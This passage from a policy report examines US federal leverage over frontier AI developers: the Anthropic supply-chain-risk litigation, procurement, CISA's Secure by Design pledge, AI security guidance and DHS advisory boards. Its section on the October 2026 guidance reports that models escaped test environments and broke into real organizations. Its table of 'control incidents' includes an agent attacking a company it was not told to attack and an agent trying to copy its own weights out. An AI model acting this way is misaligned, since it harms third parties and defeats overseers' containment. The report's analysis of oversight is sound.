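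Anthropic lost the Washington case on September 25 by two votes to one. In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. Section 4713 is also worded more broadly than section 3252, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product, without mentioning an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition.

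The wording explains only part of the disagreement. Both courts also considered whether the government had violated the Constitution, and they reached opposite conclusions on largely the same events. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the appeals court for relying on a dictionary at key points and argues that Congress had other kinds of threat in mind when it passed the 2018 act. The objection is reasonable, but the act says "any person", and many judges give a law's text more weight than its history.

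For now, the Defense Department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. The department reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed it again in September, despite comments by the Commerce Secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Lin's ruling covers the ban at other agencies and the broader boycott, but it does not require any agency to buy from Anthropic.

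The outcome could still change. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had overturned three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018.

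If the decision stands, section 4713 will be a flexible tool. At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of a vendor could be enough to justify a designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other models whose workings nobody fully understands, so under the judges' reasoning the Secretary might be able to exclude almost any AI developer he had some reason to distrust. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of the uncertainty for contractors.

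A future secretary worried about loss of control might use the same reasoning to exclude a developer that refused to share its safety tests. The exclusion would have a better chance in court than the 2026 designation did in California if the department gave notice, explained its reasons and did not retaliate for the company's statements. It would still affect only what the department and its contractors used for defense work.

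### How much leverage federal purchasing gives

The federal government's direct purchases are a small part of a leading developer's revenue. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, or at most $100 million a year on average. By February 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so the agreement came to less than 1 percent of that. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to offer their products to agencies for $1 for the first year, so losing those customers would not reduce their immediate revenue much.

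The government has more influence through its contractors. Anthropic told the California court that if it lost all business with federal agencies and defense contractors, its 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". This was a litigant's estimate, but the government did not rebut it. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. However, Hegseth's order to contractors had the weakest legal basis of any part of the government's campaign. Section 4713 lets the department control which products go into its own work, but not whether a company that makes fighter jets uses Claude in its human resources office.

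A developer that wanted federal business could agree to most of the four requirements. A contract could require it to report a theft of model weights within 72 hours, admit an auditor every year and give government evaluators early access to each new model. Some developers already give early access voluntarily. Vendors could try to limit these terms to a government version of their product. Anthropic already sells the military separate models called Claude Gov, so security rules written for those models might not protect the weights of its commercial ones. An agency that wanted broader protection would have to ask for it explicitly and might have to pay more.

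None of this binds a developer that declines the contract. Anthropic did so in February at considerable financial risk, and repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. A developer that sold only to consumers would risk less by refusing.

The government also cannot use purchasing to order a company to stop training or selling models altogether. Agencies can quickly stop using a model, as the Office of Personnel Management did when it blocked Claude on the day of President Trump's announcement. The Defense Department, which depended on Claude more heavily, gave itself up to 180 days. Neither decision required Anthropic to stop training models or selling them to everyone else.

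The government can also find it hard to stop working with a vendor. In April 2026, about a month after the designation, White House officials were discussing cooperation with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Officials who need the best available model are less able to insist on terms its developer dislikes.

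### Purchasing power used for other ends

The Anthropic dispute is uncomfortable for people who hope to make AI safer through federal contracts, because the Defense Department used its purchasing power to demand fewer restrictions on a model. Anthropic meant its two remaining limits partly as safeguards against unreliable AI. In its petition for rehearing, the company warns that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

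Still, the department had a real concern that the military could build a model into its operations and then discover during a war that the supplier forbids something the law allows. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But it argues that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial vendor keeps control over lawful military uses.

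This is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker one for calling the company a saboteur or telling unrelated businesses to avoid it. In early March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

A developer's refusal to allow safety testing might be a legitimate reason not to buy its AI model, but an official who excluded the developer would also have to guard against punishing it for its politics or public criticism. The narrower laws require written findings and notice to Congress partly to prevent such retaliation. Ordinary contract terms have fewer such protections, and a new administration could rewrite them to require the removal of safeguards instead of tests for dangerous capabilities.

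## Guidelines and pledges

Where the government cannot use an order or a contract, CISA mostly publishes advice and asks for public pledges. Neither can bind an unwilling frontier AI developer, although cybersecurity advice has sometimes later become binding when a regulator, customer or court adopted it.

### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA began a campaign called Secure by Design in April 2023, to persuade software makers to take more responsibility for their customers' security. In May 2024 it added a pledge for companies that sell software to businesses, including cloud services. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* asks each signer to work toward seven goals over the following year:

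1. Get more customers to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.
2. Reduce the use of default passwords that are the same in every copy of a product.
3. Significantly reduce at least one whole class of software flaw, such as those that let an attacker slip commands into a database.
4. Get more customers to install security updates.
5. Publish a policy that allows members of the public to test the company's products and report flaws without being sued.
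6. Publish complete and timely entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalog of software flaws.
7. Give customers the logs and other tools they need to detect an intrusion.

Companies that sign CISA's pledge promise only "a good-faith effort". Each company decides which products to start with and how to measure its progress, and CISA encourages companies that make no progress to explain what went wrong. The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA does not check whether companies keep it. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* noted that CISA would have little recourse if signers worked only on the goals they liked.

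CISA had wanted firmer commitments in the pledge. According to Cybersecurity Dive, industry executives pushed back on the original version, and companies complained that the agency was trying to regulate software security without the authority. The pledge carried no penalty, but it still had to be weakened before companies would sign it.

The goals would help an AI company's customers just as they would help any other software company's. If a business gives its employees a chatbot, multi-factor authentication makes it harder for a thief to read their conversations, and good logs help the business find out whether one did. But a developer could meet all seven goals and still protect its model weights poorly, because the pledge covers customers' security. The pledge also does not address what a model can do. It overlaps slightly with the security baseline and not at all with the other three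 requirements.

### Which AI developers signed

Sixty-eight companies signed the pledge at its launch. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) put the number at about 300 in April 2025. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a security company's blog post, found 367 names on CISA's list in June 2026.

Several large companies that develop AI have signed the pledge. CISA named Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services in the first group of signatories, along with Scale AI, which supplies training data. IBM also signed. All but Scale AI have large software or cloud businesses, which is probably why they joined.

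OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI do not appear in an undated version of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* that lists 267 names. Any of them could be among the about a hundred companies that joined later. Their absence from the list is weak evidence about their security, since a company can meet the pledge's goals without signing.

Some of the same developers have signed other statements. In August 2026 OpenAI organized an open letter calling for a worldwide increase in cyber defense, and nearly 130 organizations signed it, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*.

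### What happened after the 2025 departures

Three senior advisers ran Secure by Design. Jack Cable left in January 2025, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced in April that they had accepted the Trump administration's resignation offer. A month earlier, BSA, a trade group for large software companies, had asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it did not mention the program. Bridget Bean, then CISA's acting director, said the agency's approach would "evolve" but it remained committed to the principles.

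CISA does not appear to have formally ended the pledge. The list of signers kept growing, and the agency has kept working toward some of the same goals. In July 2026, it issued advice on programs for reporting software flaws with the National Security Agency (NSA) and partners from Japan, Britain and the Netherlands (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). In September, it published a plan to improve the data in the CVE catalog. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that outside experts were skeptical of the plan, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to measure improvement.

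Companies are unlikely to resent this technical work. It is less clear whether anyone at CISA still presses signers to show results, the part of the campaign that annoyed them. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency's October 2026 strategy promises deeper partnerships. CISA badly needs companies' goodwill, so it has little reason to embarrass them.

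Lord and Zabierek took their work to the Institute for Security and Technology in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST*, while Cable went on to run an AI security company. On November 9, 2026, Lord and Zabierek launched a nonprofit. Zabierek and Lord (2026) wrote in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* that they had built it on the idea that software should be secure by design, and that the industry's incentives still "reward speed to market over customer safety". This is a fairly discouraging assessment from people who had spent years asking companies to improve voluntarily. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, nonetheless credits them with helping to persuade hundreds of companies to sign the pledge.

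### The 2023 guidelines for AI systems

In November 2023, before the pledge, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, CISA's best-known advice on AI. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines. The countries included the United States' closest intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as well as France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Nigeria and Chile. Companies that contributed included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

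The guidelines follow an AI system through four stages of its life:

| Stage | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|
| Secure design | Work out who might attack the system and how; consider security when choosing a model |
| Secure development | Check suppliers; keep records of data, models and prompts; know where valuable assets are |
| Secure deployment | Protect the model and the computers it runs on; prepare for incidents; release a model only after a security evaluation |
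| Secure operation and maintenance | Monitor what goes into the system and what it does; issue updates safely; share lessons with others |

The guidelines include three of the four requirements in a mild form: planning for incidents, protecting the model, and testing before release. But the developer does or arranges the testing and decides whether the results are good enough. The guidelines were also meant for anyone who builds a system using AI, from a frontier developer to a small company that adds a chatbot to its website, so much of the advice is general.

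Several more specific documents followed, most of them from the same group of English-speaking allies:

- **Running AI systems (April 2024).** The NSA led this advice for organizations that install and operate models, often ones that somebody else built. It recommended keeping stored weights in a highly restricted part of the network.
- **AI data security (May 2025).** The NSA, CISA, the FBI and three allied agencies described three dangers: data from untrustworthy suppliers, data that an attacker has altered, and data that gradually stops resembling the conditions in which a model works. They recommended tracking where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes.
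- **AI in industrial control systems (December 2025).** CISA and its Australian counterpart led this advice for operators of equipment such as pumps, turbines and assembly lines. Operators should understand how AI can fail, ask whether they need it at all, test it and set rules for its use, and keep people able to step in when it goes wrong.
- **AI agents (May 2026).** CISA (2026) announced joint advice from six agencies on adopting agents carefully.

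All four are mainly for organizations that use AI or build systems around it. A water utility that followed the advice on industrial control systems would be better protected against a model sending its pumps a bad instruction, but it would have no influence on how the developer trained that model. The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 framework for AI in infrastructure included recommendations for developers, but it was also voluntary.

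### The October 2026 guidance for frontier developers

The federal government gave frontier developers more specific advice after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organizations or websites (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). On October 14, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

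Two days later, CyberScoop reported on a new set of recommendations from CISA, the NSA and an AI standards center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. It contains ten "voluntary key practices" for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision. In general terms, the agencies advise developers to:

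- give agents only the access they need for a test, and limit their connections to the outside world;
- watch for unexpected behavior, without relying on other AI systems alone to do it;
- prepare ways to stop an agent quickly, and fix the containment before starting it again;
- bring in independent outside auditors and evaluators;
- tell affected organizations and the government about incidents, and share lessons with the public.

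Executives should also take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks.

The agencies' definition of a "control incident" may be the most useful part for lawmakers. In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. The agencies also define a near miss. Both definitions cover events that the draft rule under CIRCIA, the 2022 incident reporting law, leaves out. The table assumes that the draft takes effect and covers every company involved.

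| Event | CIRCIA's draft rule | October 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals a model's weights | The developer must report it | Not a control incident |
| During a test, an agent breaks into a company it was not told to attack | The victim may have to report it | A control incident, which the developer should report |
| An agent tries to copy its own weights to an outside server, and a safeguard blocks it | No duty | At least a near miss |
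| A customer uses a model to attack a utility | The utility may have to report it | Not a control incident, because someone instructed the model |
| A test shows that a model can help make a pathogen | No duty | Not a control incident |

Congress could combine the two definitions in a single reporting law, but the last row would still need a provision of its own.

The recommendation on outside auditors responds to critics who told CyberScoop that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few small research organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and should use established cybersecurity firms. Those firms know more about securing networks and investigating break-ins, while the research organizations have more experience with models that behave deceptively, so a developer might well need both. Under voluntary guidance, the developer decides which auditors to invite and what to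 show them.

The guidance describes good incident reporting and parts of a good security baseline, and it calls for developers to be able to shut an agent down. It gives no official the power to require any of this, and a developer could ignore all ten practices without breaking federal law.

### How advice becomes binding

Advice can still gain legal force if someone with power adopts it. Regulators and government buyers have clearly adopted cybersecurity advice in this way, but the evidence is more mixed for courts and insurers.

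**Later regulation.** TSA's pipeline guidelines became the standard for a compulsory self-assessment in 2021. In 2018, the British government published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines for makers of smart devices such as cameras and door locks. Companies were slow to adopt it, so Parliament passed a law. Since April 2024, manufacturers have had to avoid universal default passwords, provide a way to report flaws, and state how long they will issue security updates. The first two requirements resemble goals in CISA's Secure by Design pledge.

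Years of voluntary use can show a regulator which measures work and what they cost. No US agency can yet turn advice into rules for frontier AI security, but at least one developer has asked for such rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026, says governments should require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. This support is useful, though companies often raise more objections once a general proposal becomes a bill.

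California's AI safety law, which took effect in January 2026, could give advice some force more indirectly. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they incorporate national standards and industry best practices, and follow what they publish. Developers would not have to adopt the October guidance, but one that wrote it into its framework could face a state penalty for ignoring it.

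**Contract terms.** The Defense Department turned NIST's guidelines on protecting sensitive information into a contract requirement and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply. Contractors that lie about meeting such requirements can be sued under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket engine maker, agreed in 2022 to pay $9 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity.

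Contract terms are also easy to remove. In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to require software vendors to attest that they followed NIST's secure development practices. The Trump administration withdrew that requirement in January 2026 and left the decision to each agency.

Private customers can do the same. Bright Defense, which sells supplier reviews, recommends that buyers use the pledge as a list of questions for their suppliers, but it gives no example of a contract that includes the pledge. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, and the industry group SAFECode have published a guide to the evidence that shows whether a company follows secure-by-design principles. A customer could demand that evidence in a contract.

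**Negligence.** Suppose a developer leaves an internet connection open during a test and its model breaks into a hospital's network. To win a negligence suit, the hospital would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. It could offer the October guidance as evidence of what a careful developer does. US courts often allow such evidence, but following the guidance would not automatically protect the developer, and departing from it would not automatically make the developer liable. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, a federal appeals court held that even an entire industry's usual practice can be negligent.

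Voluntary advice has influenced at least one important cybersecurity case. In the 2015 case about a hotel chain's data security, the appeals court noted that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had published a guidebook advising against many of the practices in question. The guidebook created no duties, but the court treated it as part of the company's fair warning. The case was an FTC enforcement action, not a negligence suit. Ohio went further in 2018 by giving companies that follow NIST's cybersecurity framework or similar standards a defense against certain lawsuits over stolen personal data.

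The October guidance is too recent to have affected the outcome of any case. It would also do little for people harmed in an attack that used a stolen model, who would have to show that the developer's poor security led to the theft and that the theft led to the attack that injured them.

Insurers can refuse to cover companies that lack basic protections. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy because the company had wrongly said it used multi-factor authentication throughout its network, and the company agreed to the cancellation. Insurers therefore enforce some of the measures that CISA recommends, but they may have chosen multi-factor authentication because of their own losses and would probably have asked about it whatever CISA said.

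Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) predicts that CISA's new recommendations for infrastructure operators will come up in regulatory examinations, insurance disputes and lawsuits. That is plausible, but the firm advises clients on such matters and cites no dispute in which this has happened. Insurers may also decline to cover AI risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording available for excluding generative AI from general liability policies.

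A company that lies about its security can be punished even if its promise was voluntary. The FTC has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary programs for protecting Europeans' data. The same reasoning could apply to a company that signed CISA's pledge and then invented its results. It would be much harder to apply to a company that did very little, because the pledge asks only for a good-faith effort.

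### Whether pledges change what companies do

Most of the published evidence about the Secure by Design pledge comes from people with a reason to be positive. CISA has written that the campaign "ignited tangible improvements" in how companies make software. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects companies' accounts of their own work, with a disclaimer that the agency does not endorse them. The companies' accounts do not follow a common format, so nobody can use them to rank the signers or add up their results.

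Some of these reports are still informative. The security company Sophos said in July 2025 that it had made progress but had not fully achieved every goal, which is more believable than a claim of complete success. Microsoft reported in April 2025 that it had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security for 11 months. But that work was part of a program Microsoft had announced in November 2023, six months before the pledge and after hackers linked to China had read US officials' e-mail through its systems. The company would probably have done most of the work without the pledge.

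An independent study of the pledge would need to measure signers' products before and after signing and compare them with the products of similar companies that did not sign. Three measurements of other voluntary efforts give some idea of what it might find.

In its code for smart devices, the British government asked manufacturers in 2018 to publish a way to report security flaws. Researchers working with the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, checked each year how many had done so. The share rose from about a tenth in 2018 to a little over a quarter in 2022. That is real progress, but most companies still had not taken this inexpensive step, even with a law on the way.

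CISA keeps a list of security flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and only federal civilian agencies have to fix them by a deadline. In 2024 the security ratings company Bitsight found that organizations in general fixed flaws on the list several times faster than other flaws, and that federal agencies were considerably more likely than others to meet the deadlines. The faster fixes suggest that advice can help, although flaws under active attack would attract attention even without a list. The federal agencies' record suggests that an order works better, even with weak penalties.

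In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety and security, including a promise to protect unreleased model weights. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored the companies' public conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. On protecting weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

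The 11 companies with those low scores may still have protected their weights. The researchers could count only what companies had made public, and developers have good reasons not to describe their defenses in detail. Government scientists can learn more by testing products directly, as they have done with the cooperation of OpenAI and Anthropic (NIST, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*). But checking weight security would require inspecting the developer's own systems, and neither the pledge nor the October guidance gives anyone the right to do that.

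## The DHS AI Safety and Security Board and other advisory bodies

In 2024 DHS set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to help write its advice. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company. The board lasted less than a year and had no power to compel developers. The Cyber Safety Review Board, another advisory body, also had no power over companies, but it published a report that badly embarrassed Microsoft.

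### How the AI board began

President Biden told DHS to create the board in his October 2023 executive order on AI. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, established it under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002. That section lets the Secretary form advisory committees and exempt them from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires open meetings and public records. DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) allowed up to 35 members, whom the Secretary could dismiss at any time. Their duties were "solely advisory in nature" and mainly concerned how infrastructure operators use AI, not how developers train it.

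DHS announced 22 members on April 26, 2024, and SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) gives the full list. Ten ran technology companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and the heads of Adobe, Amazon Web Services, AMD, Cisco and IBM. Three others ran Delta Air Lines, Northrop Grumman and Occidental Petroleum. The rest were three public officials and six academics, researchers and civil rights advocates. Meta, which also trains large models, had no seat, as an Associated Press report in the Dayton Daily News noted.

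The board first met in early May. Members discussed infrastructure security and started planning defenses against malicious uses of AI, according to The Record's *Mayorkas*, and several warned that DHS's own AI tools could perpetuate bias. GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’* reports that Mayorkas described civil rights the next day as "part and parcel" of AI safety. DHS planned quarterly meetings. On that schedule, the board would have met about three times before it finished its one main product in November.

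The board's membership was so broad that even its subject was hard to define. An Ars Technica article that CCStartup republished noted that OpenAI and Anthropic sell large language models, while Delta's chief executive was talking about tools for scheduling crews and predicting turbulence. A board that covers both has less time for the dangers specific to frontier models.

### What the framework asked of developers

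On November 14, 2024, DHS released its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which made recommendations to five groups. The table gives examples from a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird.

| Group | Examples of what DHS recommended |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Scan for threats, or let customers do so; agree with customers on how to report suspicious activity |
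| AI developers | Look for dangerous capabilities; test that models work reliably; help infrastructure customers assess their own risks |
| Infrastructure owners and operators | Keep people involved in decisions that could harm infrastructure; be open about using AI to provide services |
| Civil society | Work with developers on standards; educate policymakers and the public |
| Public sector | Fund responsible uses of AI in government services; avoid uses that discriminate or invade privacy |

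The advice to developers came fairly close to the concerns of AI safety researchers. DHS asked developers to adopt and follow a strategy for identifying capabilities in cybersecurity, the physical and life sciences, and autonomous activity that could affect infrastructure. It also asked them to support independent assessments of models that posed heightened risks, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*. This resembles testing before release, but a developer could skip the tests, keep the results from the government, or release the model regardless of the results. The framework also recommended ordinary security measures and incident response plans. Neither the board nor DHS could enforce any of this advice, so the framework could not impose any of the four requirements on an unwilling company.

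Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reports that all 23 board members (one more than at the start) supported the framework, and that Mayorkas expected them to adopt it and persuade others to do the same. There appears to be no public assessment of whether they did. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google followed the framework's advice on dangerous capabilities, it would be hard to credit the board, because all three had published their own policies on testing for such capabilities before November 2024.

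The framework may still be useful to lawmakers. It suggested that government agencies could use laws and regulation to advance AI standards, and that laws should clarify how companies report incidents. A legislator proposing a reporting duty could remind the developers on the board that they had supported such a duty in principle. But the wording is general enough that a developer could support the framework and still oppose almost any particular bill.

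### Whether developers should have had seats

Thirteen of the original 22 members ran large companies, and critics objected to how many of those companies sold AI. A developer could use its seat to steer DHS toward measures it had already taken and away from expensive ones. The board's exemption from open meetings made this problem worse, because outsiders could not check which members had argued for what. Developers of open-source AI also complained that nobody on the board represented them, according to ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*.

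Mayorkas replied that the board was supposed to produce practical solutions instead of theory, and that it was "very important to bring key developers" onto it (Shepardson, 2024, *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board*). This is a good answer for a voluntary framework, because the developers knew more about their models than DHS did and the framework would have been nearly useless if they had rejected it.

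The reply would be much weaker for a board that advised on binding rules. Unanimous support would be expected if the members had dropped anything a company strongly disliked, although there is no public evidence that they did. A future board could hear from developers as witnesses and leave the recommendations to people with no stake in the result, but the companies would probably cooperate less.

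### How the board ended

On January 20, 2025, Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman issued a memo dismissing the members of every DHS advisory committee. Its stated aim was "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order the same day. The board formally existed without members for about six weeks, until DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished it and seven other bodies, effective March 7.

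One of the other seven was the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), the arrangement that had let companies and officials confer in confidence. Sources disagree about how the two were related. The Congressional Research Service describes the AI board as one of several bodies that DHS established under CIPAC's auspices, but the official documents do not support this:

- The AI board's founding notice cites Biden's order and section 871, and does not mention CIPAC.
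- The termination notice lists the two bodies separately.
- Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, sent DHS a list of its committees in January 2025. It gives Biden's order as the AI board's authority and the Homeland Security Act as CIPAC's.

CIPAC also relied on section 871, according to a DHS notice in the Federal Register (2020). The two bodies therefore appear to have used the same statutory power without either depending on the other, so replacing CIPAC does not bring back the AI board. A future secretary could create a new AI board under section 871 without waiting for Congress or an executive order, and the next secretary could abolish it just as easily.

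### What the Cyber Safety Review Board did without a subpoena

The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022 under an earlier Biden order. Its members, government officials and private experts, studied major cyber incidents and recommended improvements. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* notes that the board had no regulatory or enforcement authority and could not subpoena documents or witnesses. It completed three reviews, which covered a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the hacking group Lapsus$, and a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's e-mail service.

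In the Microsoft case, hackers linked to China stole tens of thousands of e-mails from the State Department. The board concluded in early 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. It found that the company had put sales and speed to market ahead of security, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Microsoft's main security program was already under way when the report was published, but the company expanded it about a month later and tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. SecurityWeek's claim that the report triggered major changes at Microsoft is therefore partly right. No comparable change can be traced to the AI board's framework.

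Several circumstances helped the review board. It was investigating one incident at one company, and it could publish its findings. The government was also a victim of the attack, so it had its own evidence, and it was a customer that Microsoft wanted to keep. After a theft of model weights, an AI developer could refuse to cooperate if all the evidence was on its own computers and it sold little to the government. A board without subpoena power would then have little to report.

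The AI board was poorly suited to investigations. It wrote general advice for whole industries, and investigating OpenAI or Anthropic would have required members to judge a colleague's company. The review board also had industry members, including a Google vice president, but a board that investigates single cases can ask members with a conflict of interest to step aside. That is much harder when the subject is frontier AI as a whole and most of the leading developers have a seat.

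Huffman's memo also removed the review board's members, who were then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into nine US telecommunications companies. Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Cybersecurity Dive that replacing advisers was fairly standard for a new administration, but she regretted anything that hindered the investigation. Peters also accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers, but he objected that DHS had no replacements ready.

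The review board may still exist in law, because the March termination notice did not list it, but it does not appear to have resumed work. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft's e-mail service, air traffic, JPMorgan Chase and a classified network at the National Security Agency within days of each other. Rosenzweig (2026) complained in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that the public had to rely on the affected organizations' explanations, and noted that the White House no longer had a national cyber director either.

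Members of Congress have proposed replacements that would cover AI. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The most important detail in any such bill is whether the board could subpoena records from a developer unwilling to provide them. A board with that power could establish what happened in an incident, but it would need further powers to make the developer fix the cause.

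### Confidential meetings, from CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

CIPAC was much older than either board. DHS established it on March 24, 2006, according to CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023). It covered meetings between officials and company representatives in all 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

Its main value was an exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Officials can usually call one company privately, but if they invite several power companies to agree on advice to the government, the act may require them to announce the meeting, open it to the public and keep public records. A company would be foolish to describe an unrepaired weakness in its control systems under those conditions. AI developers would have the same reason not to warn officials and infrastructure operators about a way around a model's safeguards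 before fixing it.

Confidentiality also hides lobbying. The public could not easily tell whether companies in a closed meeting were sharing warnings about threats or arguing against regulation.

Some protections remained after CIPAC ended in March 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that the industry's own councils could keep operating, and a 2002 law still protects information about vulnerabilities that a company gives DHS in good faith. A single developer could therefore still report a weakness in confidence, but companies lost the assurance that they could discuss it confidentially as a group with officials. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said in April 2025 that she would reinstate CIPAC, but more than a year passed before DHS had a replacement.

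That replacement is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). DHS established it in a notice published on July 1, 2026, and exempted it, like its predecessor, from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. It allows four kinds of council, organized by sector, across sectors, by industry and by region.

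Kelly Murray, the former head of chemical security at CISA, writes in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that companies that never fitted the sector system could now join an industry council. Her examples are data center operators and advanced technology firms. Frontier AI developers could presumably have their own council.

Murray is more cautious about who controls the councils. Companies largely ran the old sector councils themselves, but CISA must now approve each council, its leaders and its members. This could help CISA keep a council from representing only the largest companies, but it could also make companies less candid, particularly if they suspect that politics affects who gets a seat.

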